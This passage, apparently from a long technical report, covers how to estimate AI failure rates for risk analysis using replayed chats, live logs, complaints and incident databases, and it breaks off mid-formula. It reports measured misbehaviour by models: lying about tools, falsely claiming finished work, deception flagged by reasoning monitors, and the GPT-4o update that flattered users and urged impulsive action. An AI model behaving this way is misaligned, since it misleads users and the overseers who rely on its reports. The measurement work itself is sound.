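Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private traffic, so Williams and colleagues tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats. The team took 100,000 of these conversations and regenerated the last response with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

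Estimates from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. This is surprisingly accurate for conversations that were two or three years old, but still too imprecise to detect modest differences between models. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower live rate in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

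WildChat can also reveal failures that did not exist when people wrote the prompts. In Sheahan and Carroll's companion study, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking about as often on WildChat as in live use.

Outside researchers usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1 times, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll give 3.6 and 4.0 times for the same comparison because they tested five models, adding GPT-5 and the older o3 to the three in the paper.

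Errors were far larger for six categories tied to tool use or longer tasks, such as lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished the work. Sheahan and Carroll describe them as about 37 times as large as in the other categories. That figure can't refer to the factor errors used above, since the average for all misaligned behaviour, including these six categories, was only 3.6 times. Larger errors are unsurprising here because old chats like those in WildChat contain few situations in which a model could misreport a long task. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations have no more than two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting.

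The shop would therefore learn little from WildChat about an assistant that searches documents and processes refunds. It should replay its own customers' conversations if it has enough of them. A new shop with no records could use public chats to get a rough idea of general failures such as harassment, but it would first have to consider how its customers differ from WildChat's users.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each response was misaligned. They acknowledge that an OpenAI grader might favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the grader hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share that bias. A comparison with Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that uses invented scenarios, is more reassuring. Eleven of the models also appeared in a ranking based on Petri, and the two rankings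 put 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. This supports the order of the models but not their failure rates, which are needed for an occurrence rating.

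## Failure rates measured in live traffic

Once the billing assistant is in service, the shop can sample real responses from its logs and count the bad ones. The sample reflects the customers' questions, the current system prompt and whatever the search tool returned. The count can still be wrong if the logs leave out some conversations or if the grader can't tell whether a response was right.

### Drawing a sample

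The shop first decides which conversations are eligible, such as all those in June except tests by its own staff. It then samples responses at random to estimate the failure rate per response, or customers at random to estimate what a typical customer experiences. Suppose 1,000 customers each received two responses and one reseller received 2,000. About half of a random sample of responses will come from the reseller, but the reseller will hardly ever appear if the shop picks customers at random and takes one response from each.

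Software usually removes names, addresses and other identifying details before anyone reads the sample, which can make correct responses look wrong. For example, the software might remove an order number from a customer's message but miss the same number in the response, where it would then appear to be made up. GPT-5.5 seemed to fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4 when OpenAI tested it on conversations treated this way, but the company suspected that removing details was causing false positives. A few reviewers with access to the original text could check whether the flagged responses contain real errors.

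### Excluded conversations and filters

Williams and colleagues' ChatGPT sample excluded temporary chats, business accounts and API traffic, among other things. People may choose a temporary chat because the subject is sensitive, so the sample could understate how often users discuss their health or self-harm. Business users probably ask more about contracts and internal documents. API traffic comes from other companies' products, which have their own system prompts and, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), often lack a browsing tool.

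If a share w of the traffic is missing from the logs, the overall failure rate is

overall rate = (1 − w) × rate in the logs + w × rate in the missing traffic

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports errors in 6.1% of responses with search and 12.0% without. If 30% of responses came from products without search, the overall rate would be 7.9%, but logs that covered only the other 70% would show 6.1%. When nothing is known about the missing traffic, the formula gives only a wide range. If a tenth of the shop's customers refuse to let it read their conversations and the rest see a failure rate of 0.25%, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.23% to 10.2%. To narrow that range, the shop would need some reason to believe that the customers who refuse ask similar questions to the rest.

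As with replays, a failure rate measured before the filters act overstates what customers see, but one measured after filtering can be too low. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, content that should have been blocked usually gets through because a classifier underestimates its severity. If a similar classifier grades the logs, it will tend to miss the same responses, making the filter look better than it is. People should therefore read some of the responses that neither the filter nor the grader flagged.

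### Factual errors in ChatGPT

In August 2025 OpenAI tested four models on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with browsing switched on. A language model with web access picked out the factual claims in each response and checked them. OpenAI reported these results:

| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
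| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |

The share of claims that were wrong includes minor errors, while the share of responses with errors counts only major ones. By these figures, gpt-5-thinking made about one wrong claim for every three responses. If those errors had occurred independently, about 29% of responses would have contained at least one. The 4.8% of responses counted as having a major error therefore probably understates how many contained a mistake of any kind.

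People who independently checked the claims agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. This is somewhat reassuring, but a 25% disagreement rate is large compared with error rates of 5% to 13%. Nobody can apply the usual correction for the grader's mistakes without knowing its sensitivity and specificity.

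The results for GPT-5.2 followed in December 2025. OpenAI took a set of real ChatGPT queries with identifying details removed and ran the models at maximum reasoning effort:

| Responses with an error | With search | Without search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 8.8% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 6.1% | 12.0% |

The new model gave 30% fewer faulty responses with search but only about 6% fewer without it. OpenAI ran these tests in a research environment and says the live product's output may differ slightly.

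o3's 22.0% in August and GPT-5.2's 6.1% in December do not seem to come from comparable tests. AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%, new data shows* reports that in OpenAI's December results, 7.3% of GPT-5 Thinking's responses had a major error and 1.1% of its claims had an error. The August figures for the same model were 4.8% and 4.5%. Since one rate rose by half and the other fell by three quarters, OpenAI must have changed something about the test, such as the prompts, the grader or the way it counted claims. Newer models were not always more accurate within the December test, where the share of responses with a major error was 7.3% for GPT-5, 8.8% for GPT-5.1 and 5.8% for GPT-5.2.

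The December figures appear to be the latest of their kind. OpenAI's 2026 system cards report factual accuracy on harder prompts, including difficult medical, legal and financial questions, and conversations that users had flagged for errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports roughly 60% fewer factual errors for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5 Instant on all three of its prompt sets, but warns that these results do not reflect how common errors are in production. OpenAI likewise expects GPT-6 Astra's error rates to be much lower in use than in its test.

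An analyst shouldn't multiply an old production rate by these improvements either. The gain on hard prompts may be larger or smaller than the gain on ordinary ones, and its size depends on whether it is measured per claim or per response. On conversations that users had flagged, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5.4 by 23% per claim but only 3% per response, because it made more claims in each response.

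### Measurements on live users before a full release

A developer can also run an A/B test, giving a new model to a random group of users while the others keep the old one. Both groups send similar prompts during the same weeks, so a difference in failure rates is probably due to the model. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) used an A/B test to measure deception. Monitors of the models' written reasoning detected deception 1.6% of the time for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 7.7% of the time for GPT-5.1 Thinking.

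Results on some staged tests moved in the opposite direction. When OpenAI removed the image from a question and demanded an answer in a strict format, GPT-5.2 made up an answer in 88.8% of cases, compared with 34.3% for GPT-5.1. The deception rate on impossible coding tasks rose from 17.6% for GPT-5.1 to 25.6% for GPT-5.2. These situations are presumably rare in ordinary traffic, so they hardly affect the average. The missing-image result would still matter to a company whose customers often forget to attach a photo.

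"Deception" is a broad category in this test that includes overconfident answers and invented citations. Williams and colleagues later found fabricated facts in only 0.27% of GPT-5.2's live responses and lies about tools in 0.07%. Either the 1.6% includes many other failures, or the standards differed between the two sets of monitors.

Developers sometimes publish only the relative change in a failure rate. OpenAI found that flattery and excessive agreement were 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. An offline test had shown a 64% drop. Since OpenAI gave no live rate for either model, these figures aren't enough to assign an occurrence rating.

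### Sensitive conversations

The most widely reported figures from live traffic describe what users say, not what the model says. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users and messages show signs of three problems:

| Possible sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
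| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% comes to over a million people, as TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) pointed out. The share of users counts only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

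For an FMEA, the failure is a bad response to such a message. As with attacks, its rate is the share of messages that raise the subject multiplied by the share of those that the model answers badly. OpenAI didn't publish the second share for live traffic. It estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut undesired responses by 65% for suicide and self-harm, but the remaining failure rate depends on the rate before the update. If the model had answered 10% of messages about suicide badly, the update would leave 3.5%, or about 1.8 failures per 100,000 messages of all kinds. If it had answered 1% badly, the update would leave about 0.18 per 100,000.

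OpenAI also tested responses in more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and its automatic grader found 91% acceptable. If the other 9% matched the failure rate for such conversations in live traffic, there would be 4.5 failures per 100,000 messages. This estimate is probably too high, because OpenAI chose the conversations for their difficulty. The standard for an acceptable response is also uncertain, since the clinicians who rated responses agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

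The estimates of how often users raise these subjects are also sensitive to classifier errors, because false flags distort an estimate most when real cases are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 ordinary messages could produce the entire 0.01% for psychosis and mania. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

Anthropic has published both types of figure for its Claude models. In 2025 it estimated that 2.9% of Claude conversations were about emotional support, advice or companionship, which measures how often people raise such subjects. In a 2026 study of about 1.5 million conversations, it found that roughly one in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude confirmed an unfounded belief. The second figure is closer to a failure rate, although it measures potential rather than confirmed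 harm. Neither figure can be compared with OpenAI's because the categories differ.

Rare failures are also hard to track from one version to the next. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesired responses among live users. Both results could be right, because the simulated users were deliberately difficult. But the live test, whose size OpenAI doesn't give, may have been too small to detect an increase. If 0.05% of messages concern suicide, a million messages contain about 500. If 1% of those were answered badly, there would be five failures, and a doubling to ten could easily be due to chance.

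### Real conversations studied by others

Outside researchers can have people grade published conversations. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) did so for 400 real dialogues with 25 models, each with two questions and two responses. It found hallucinations in 31.4% of the 800 responses and 40.8% of the dialogues. Both responses contained hallucinations in 88 dialogues, compared with about 39 expected if errors were independent, so a user who has received one wrong answer is more likely than average to receive another. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates are weak evidence of how often current models hallucinate.

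A firm with a deployed system can check its own responses. *K-FinHallu* (2026) reports on a Korean financial service that answers from retrieved documents. Assessors reviewed 2,265 responses and flagged 960 as having some kind of error. Experts then examined 434 of the flagged responses and confirmed 224 (51.6%) as hallucinations. Applying that share to all 960 gives an estimated hallucination rate of 21.9% for the 2,265 responses.

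If the experts chose the 434 at random, sampling error puts the rate between about 20% and 24%. Counting only the confirmed cases gives a minimum of 9.9%. The rate would be higher than 21.9% if the assessors missed hallucinations among the 1,305 responses they passed. The errors also included poor handling of attacks on the system, which suggests that some questions came from testers rather than ordinary customers. Even so, an estimate this high for a working product shows why a shop shouldn't assume its own assistant has the same rate as ChatGPT.

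Simulated users are not a reliable substitute for real ones. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) found more hallucinations when people used an assistant than when language models played the user. People asked for more specific things than the models did, such as a particular weather forecast or web address. But part of the gap may come from grading, because participants marked their own conversations while outside annotators marked the simulated ones.

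### Changes behind an unchanged name

A failure rate measured from logs a few months old may not describe the current version of a model. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, so errors became about three times as common. It also answered fewer sensitive questions directly (5%, down from 21%), which probably made harmful output rarer.

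Companies still change models after deployment. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a new version of GPT-4o after it began to flatter users excessively. Since August 2026 the name GPT-5.6 Sol has referred to two models, because OpenAI updated the one in ChatGPT but kept the July version in its coding tool, Codex, and in ChatGPT Work. A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) that records only that name would not show which of the two models it covers.

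The failure rate can also change even if the models stay the same. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT, a router sent each question to the fast model or the reasoning model, and OpenAI kept training the router on how people used the service. At the August 2025 error rates, 10.2% of responses would contain major errors if the router sent 20% of questions to the reasoning model, and 8.9% would if it sent 40%.

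Other apparent changes in failure rates come from changes in the test. In December 2025, OpenAI reported unsafe responses to 7.0% of its difficult prompts about violence for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 4.7% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. In April 2026, it reported 20.0% and 12.3% for the same models. OpenAI says it tests the latest versions of older models and that its evaluations vary somewhat. Because both rates rose to more than 2.5 times their earlier values, a change in the prompts or the grader seems more likely than a similar decline in the safety of two separate models.

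The shop can distinguish these causes by keeping a fixed set of questions and a set of old responses. Each month it runs the questions through the assistant and has the grader mark the old responses again. If the marks on the old responses change, the grader has changed. If the marks stay the same but the assistant does worse on the fixed questions, the model or its tools have probably changed. If both results stay the same but the live failure rate rises, customers are probably asking different things.

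### What the logs leave out

A grader with web access can check a public fact, but much of what people discuss is private. Suppose a shop's AI assistant tells a customer that she can't return a lamp, which is correct only if she bought it in a clearance sale. If the log doesn't show whether she did, graders can't tell whether the response was right. The shop should let them mark such responses as uncheckable rather than guess. If they mark 25 of 10,000 responses as wrong and 400 as uncheckable, the failure rate is between 0.25% and 4.25%, depending on how many of the uncheckable responses are wrong.

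Logs also end before some harms occur. A customer who receives the wrong refund deadline may thank the assistant and lose the refund two weeks later. The shop can find some of these cases by looking up late refund requests and reading what the assistant told those customers. The developer of a general chatbot usually has no record of what a user did next, so it can count bad responses but not the injuries or losses that followed.

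## User reports, complaints and incident databases

Complaints can reveal some harms that the logs miss. But a company hears about only some of its product's failures, and the share it hears about varies greatly by type of failure, so a count of complaints is a poor basis for an occurrence rating.

### From a failure to a report

Before the shop hears about a wrong refund deadline, the customer has to notice the mistake, attribute it to the assistant, find a way to report it and take the trouble to do so. The expected number of reports is

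reports = failures × P(notice) × P(attribute) × P(find a channel) × P(bother)

Each probability applies only to customers who got through the earlier steps. The table uses invented probabilities for 1,000 failures of each kind:

| | Crash | Abusive message | Wrong refund deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices the failure | 100% | 95% | 10% |
| Attributes it to the assistant | 90% | 100% | 50% |
| Finds a way to report it | 50% | 50% | 50% |
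| Bothers to report it | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| **Reports per 1,000 failures** | **45** | **190** | **5** |

The shop would receive 38 times as many complaints about abusive messages as about wrong deadlines, although both happened equally often. A crash interrupts the customer, and an insult is obvious. But a wrong deadline looks just like a right one to a customer who asked because she didn't know the answer. She may find out only when the shop refuses her refund. By then she has closed the chat window, where the feedback button was, and she may blame the staff or her own memory.

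In theory, the shop could estimate the number of failures by dividing the number of complaints by the product of the four probabilities. Five complaints divided by 0.005 gives 1,000 failures. But if each probability could be half or twice its assumed value, the true number could be anywhere from about 60 to 16,000.

### How often users notice an error

Hallucinations probably go unreported mainly because users don't notice them, but researchers have seldom measured whether users notice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of people who used AI for advice and other tasks. Nearly all tested whether people relied on the output, but only two examined whether people became suspicious of it. A person may doubt an answer and use it anyway, so reliance doesn't always mean a lack of suspicion.

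How a model presents an answer affects how much people trust it. In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the response gave sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators recognised fewer errors as answers became more plausible and fluent. A new model that writes better could therefore draw fewer complaints even if it makes as many mistakes.

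In a survey for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had experienced hallucinations, 18% said they had not, and 14% were unsure. These figures don't show how often users detect hallucinations, because someone who has believed every hallucination would also answer "no". More than half of those who had noticed hallucinations said they recognized them by their poor quality, so they may have missed the well-written ones. Knowing the subject also helps users notice errors. The computer engineering students in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) mostly spotted errors in coding and other technical topics.

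A general warning does little to help users catch errors. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used diagnostic advice. A similar notice under a shop's chat window may not lead more customers to catch a wrong deadline.

There is less evidence on attribution. *The AI Invisibility Effect* (Kraishan, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million app reviews to study how people respond to AI they don't recognise as AI. A customer who mistakes the billing assistant for a human agent would complain about the agent, and the shop might never connect the complaint with the model.

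### Feedback buttons and app reviews

Even people who are visibly annoyed rarely press a feedback button. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant over nine weeks. They gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%), spread over 2% of conversations.

The developers gave much more feedback in their typed messages than through the feedback buttons. A language model classified about 7% of the messages as negative, and human reviewers agreed with 85% of a sample of those labels. That implies more than 2,000 negative messages, compared with about 200 button presses in total, positive and negative. At most one negative reaction in ten can therefore have come with a thumbs-down. These were professionals using a tool at work, so the share may differ for a shop's customers.

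Users' typed reactions, like their clicks on feedback buttons, don't reliably show whether a response is correct. Nam and colleagues point out that a user may be satisfied with a subtly incorrect response or frustrated by a correct one.

Massenon, Gambo and colleagues (2025), in *My AI is Lying to Me*, examined what people complain about in reviews of AI apps. They collected 3 million reviews of 90 apps, used keywords to narrow them to about 20,000, and read 1,000 of those. They confirmed 350 reports of hallucinations, using a broad definition that includes gibberish. Factual errors made up 38% of these reports, nonsensical or irrelevant output 25%, and invented information 15%.

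The mix of complaints can differ greatly from the mix of failures. If users reported half of all nonsensical outputs but only 5% of factual errors, the true ratio of factual errors to nonsense would be about 15 to 1, rather than the 1.5 to 1 seen in complaints. The keywords, which included "gibberish", "wrong info" and "made up", also influenced the mix of complaints.

Massenon and colleagues estimate that 1.75% of the filtered reviews describe a hallucination. They divided the 350 confirmed reports by all 20,000 filtered reviews, although they had read only 1,000 of them. Among the reviews they read, the share was 35%. Neither percentage is a failure rate, because neither accounts for how often people used the apps.

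### What drug-safety reporting can teach

Medicine has much better evidence on under-reporting, because researchers can follow patients closely and compare the reactions they find with those that doctors and others report. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a systematic review of 37 studies from 12 countries, found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. The middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. The true number of reactions is about 17 times the number of reports if 94% go unreported, about 6 times if 82% do, and 50 times if 98% do.

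Severe reactions are more likely to reach the authorities, though not always. A Canadian study cited in *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* covered 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, and found reports for only 4%. The effect of severity is clearer in *Active monitoring vs. spontaneous reporting of antineoplastic drug–related adverse drug reactions*, which compared two ways of finding reactions to cancer drugs over the same period:

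| Severity | Found by active monitoring | Reported spontaneously | Reports as a share of reactions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 95 | 15 | 16% |
| Moderate | 45 | 20 | 44% |
| Severe | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| All | 160 | 50 | 31% |

Severe reactions made up 30% of the reports but only 12.5% of the reactions found by monitoring. Anyone relying on the reports alone would think a typical reaction is much more severe than it is.

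The reporting rate can also differ between similar products. In the Valencia region of Spain, doctors and others reported about 28% of the cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, that followed COVID-19 vaccination. *Incidence of Guillain–Barré Syndrome Following COVID-19 Vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 Infection* found that the share reported depended on the type of vaccine, possibly because some had received more publicity. It cites another study in which the share ranged from 12% to 64%, depending on the vaccine. If reporting rates for language models differed as much, one model could receive five times as many complaints as another with the same failure rate.

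Reports can increase without any increase in harm. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* attributes the growth of the European database mainly to non-serious reports from patients and other lay people after a change in the law. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents* notes that media attention and the newness of a drug can also affect reporting. A shop that launches a new assistant with a prominent feedback button should expect a similar effect.

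The reasons for not reporting correspond to several steps of the chain. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 studies. Ignorance, such as not knowing how to recognise or report a reaction, came up in 86% of them, and lethargy, such as lack of time or interest, in 85%. In 34% of the studies, professionals said it was nearly impossible to be sure that a drug had caused the reaction. These percentages are shares of studies. Within the studies that mentioned lethargy, an average of a third of respondents gave it as a reason.

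The 94% figure doesn't apply to language models. Pressing a feedback button takes less effort than filling in a medical form, which should make reports more common. But a misinformed customer, unlike a patient with a rash, may not know that anything is wrong, which could make reports less common.

The shop can still use the same method of comparison. Suppose a random sample of its logs gives a failure rate of 0.25%, or about 250 failures in 100,000 responses, and customers complained about three of those failures. Customers then reported about 1.2% of failures. The shop could use that percentage to interpret complaints about the same failure over the next few weeks, but it would need a new sample after a change to the model or the feedback button. Until it has made this comparison, it should describe its complaint figures as reporting rates, as *Adverse Events Following Yellow Fever Vaccination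 in Older Adults in Colombia, 2024–2025* does with its own.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User ratings can improve while a model gets worse, as happened with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement).

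Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and an A/B test suggested that the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not specifically identify sycophancy, and none of the launch tests measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users. The rollout ended on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear, so OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

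The ratings could have misled the company because thumbs-down ratings for flattery can fall even as flattery becomes more common. Suppose the share of flattering responses doubles from 5% to 10%, but the flattery becomes more pleasing, so users mark down 0.3% of flattering responses instead of 1%. In 100,000 responses, flattering responses rise from 5,000 to 10,000, while thumbs-down ratings for flattery fall from 50 to 30.

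Training on ratings makes this more likely, because it rewards any behaviour that users like, including harmful behaviour. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Still, feedback after the full release helped to reveal within days what the earlier tests had missed. OpenAI has not said how many users complained or how often the model flattered them, so the episode is evidence that the failure occurs but gives no rate. OpenAI now says it will block a launch over concerns from expert testers even if an A/B test looks good.

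### Incident databases

Some failures become public and end up in databases such as the AI Incident Database, where people submit reports of harm and editors review them. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth et al., 2025) classified what went wrong in 499 generative AI incidents from two such databases. Malicious use was a factor in 198 incidents, undisclosed or unwelcome use in 80, and hallucination in 56. An incident could fall into several categories.

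Hallucination was a factor in 11% of the incidents, but this figure does not measure how often models hallucinate, because the databases do not count the billions of responses that caused no reported harm. They also over-represent newsworthy events, so a deepfake of a politician is much more likely to appear than a wrong refund deadline. Li and colleagues warn that people often conceal their use of AI at work, and that harms that build up slowly, such as a loss of critical thinking, rarely appear because the databases record single events.

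The severity of the incidents is also uncertain. When a report did not establish whether harm had occurred, Li and colleagues assumed it had. They classified one incident, in which a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, as if the decision had been wrong.

Incident reports are more useful for filling in the cause and effect columns of an FMEA. When someone presented false information from a model in court, Li and colleagues usually found both that the model had invented the information and that the user had not checked it. An engineer could reduce the harm by addressing either failure. Most incidents harmed people who had not used the AI system themselves, but among those that harmed users, hallucination was the most common cause.

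### Court filings with invented citations

The most detailed public record of a single type of hallucination is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a list of court cases kept by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris. It generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. The list had 116 cases in May 2025 (Willison, 2025) and about 712 in late December (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives a total of 2,334 for November 2026, 20 times the May 2025 figure.

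Such a rise is a good reason to add invented citations to a legal product's FMEA, but it doesn't show that models became less reliable. More people may have used AI to write filings, judges may have checked citations more carefully, and Charlotin probably received more referrals as his list became known.

A recent fall in cases is just as hard to interpret. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models and tools, but delays in finding cases could also explain some of it. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, the current list has about 944 cases from before 2026, compared with the 712 it had in late December 2025. About a quarter of these older cases would have been added since then, and the counts for the latest quarters may grow in the same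 way.

Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered". UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cautions that the lists contain only cases where someone got caught and the court reported it. Settling whether there are many cases would require knowing how many filings people wrote with AI. The first three quarters of 2026 produced 1,273 listed cases. If people had used AI to write a million filings in that time, 0.13% would be on the list, and if they had written 20 million, 0.006% would be. Both would be minimum rates, since nobody knows how many invented citations went unnoticed.

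The same problem affects comparisons between groups. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally attributes 64% of the entries in a British list to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers. Lee warns that these shares don't show which group makes more errors, because the list doesn't include the number of filings from each. The list also mixes confirmed, suspected and disputed cases, so some entries may not involve AI.

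### Estimating the unreported total from two lists

Capture–recapture estimates how many cases are missing from two incomplete lists. Ecologists use it to count animals. To count the fish in a lake, they catch and mark some, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks. If a tenth are marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish in the lake.

For failures, let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers on the two lists, m the number on both, and N the unknown total. If the lists are independent, the first should contain about the same share of the second list as it does of all failures, so m/n₂ ≈ n₁/N. Rearranging gives

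N ≈ n₁ · n₂ / m

Suppose 60 customers email the shop about a wrong deadline, 40 press the thumbs-down button, and 12 do both. The estimate is 60 × 40 / 12 = 200 failures. The shop received reports of 88 of them, which leaves an estimated 112 unreported. The standard error is large, about 40, because only 12 customers did both.

This estimate could still be far too low. Suppose the assistant gave 1,000 wrong deadlines and only 200 customers noticed. If 30% of those 200 sent an email and, independently, 20% pressed the button, the shop would get the figures above. The method correctly estimates the number of failures that customers noticed, but it misses the other 800. The two lists are not independent samples of all failures, because a customer has to notice the mistake before making either kind of report.

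Dependence can also raise the estimate. Customers who have pressed the button may feel they have done enough and not send an email. If this reduced the overlap from 12 to 3, the estimate would rise from 200 to 800. With three or more lists, statisticians can model some of this dependence, but they still have no data on failures that could never appear on any list.

The legal databases have the same limitation. In June 2026, UNC Law Library counted 889 American cases with a warning about invented citations on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw, a competing research service. It did not report the overlap. If 700 cases were on both, the estimated total would be 889 × 797 / 700, or about 1,012. Charlotin's list already had 1,058 American cases at that time, so either the inclusion rules differ or the two services tend to find the same cases, which is plausible because both draw on published court decisions.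 Even a perfect estimate from these lists would cover only decisions that discuss invented citations, and would miss any fake citation that neither the judge nor the opposing lawyer noticed.

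## Whether a rate measured in one deployment holds in another

A team planning a new product has no logs or complaints from it yet, so it often has to use a failure rate measured in another product. That rate can be badly wrong even if both products use the same model, because their customers may ask for different things. Simple arithmetic can correct for a different mix of requests, but not for a different system prompt, document collection or provider.

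### The failure rate by kind of request

The failure rate is an average over all prompts. An analyst can sort the prompts into kinds and average over those instead:

failure rate = Σ (share of traffic × failure rate for that kind)

Suppose a model gives a bad response to 1% of small talk, 3% of requests for summaries and 30% of questions about obscure facts. The table shows what happens when a companion app and a reference service both use it:

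| Kind of request | Failure rate | Companion app: share of traffic | Companion app: failures per 100 requests | Reference service: share of traffic | Reference service: failures per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk | 1% | 80% | 0.80 | 20% | 0.20 |
| Summaries | 3% | 18% | 0.54 | 30% | 0.90 |
| Obscure facts | 30% | 2% | 0.60 | 50% | 15.00 |
| **All requests** | | **100%** | **1.94** | **100%** | **16.10** |

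The same model fails about 1.9% of the time in the companion app and 16% of the time in the other product. Questions about obscure facts make up only 2% of the companion app's traffic but account for 31% of its failures. If their true share were 4%, with correspondingly less small talk, the app's failure rate would be 2.5%.

The kinds of request should differ in how often the model fails on them. Benchmark results suggest grouping requests by how rare the facts are and whether the model has a source to work from. Separating health questions from travel questions doesn't help if the model gets both wrong equally often.

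### When reweighting is legitimate

Reweighting keeps the old product's failure rate for each kind of request but uses the new product's traffic shares. This is valid if both products use the same definition of failure and the same grader, if each kind of request has the same failure rate in both, and if the new product receives no kind of request that the old one lacked. A team can check these conditions with a pilot, such as a trial release to a few hundred customers.

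The team can check the grading by running the new product's grader on a few hundred of the old responses. If it flags 5% of them and the original grader flagged 3%, the old rates need correcting before the team uses them. The grader may also make more mistakes on the new product's responses, so people should label a sample of those too.

To check the rates, the team can grade 200 pilot responses of each kind and compare the number of failures with what the old rates predict:

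| Kind of request | Old rate | Failures expected in 200 | Range consistent with the old rate | Chance of detecting a doubled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk | 1% | 2 | 0–5 | 21% |
| Summaries | 3% | 6 | 2–11 | 54% |
| Obscure facts | 30% | 60 | 47–73 | nearly 100% |

A pilot of this size would usually miss a doubling of the failure rate for small talk. Such a doubling would add only 0.2 percentage points to the reference service's overall failure rate, but it would raise the companion app's from 1.9% to 2.7%. The companion app therefore needs a larger sample of small talk.

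To look for new kinds of request, people can sort 300 randomly chosen pilot requests and label any that don't fit an existing category "other". If there are none, new kinds probably make up less than 1% of traffic. They could still add up to 0.3 percentage points to the overall failure rate if they fail 30% of the time. If 5% of requests are "other" and nobody has graded the responses, they could add anywhere from 0 to 5 points.

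The precision of a reweighted rate F depends on the number of requests, N, that the team sorted to estimate the new shares, and on the number of old responses, nₖ, that it graded for each kind. If wₖ is the share of kind k, rₖ is its failure rate and the samples are independent, the variance is approximately

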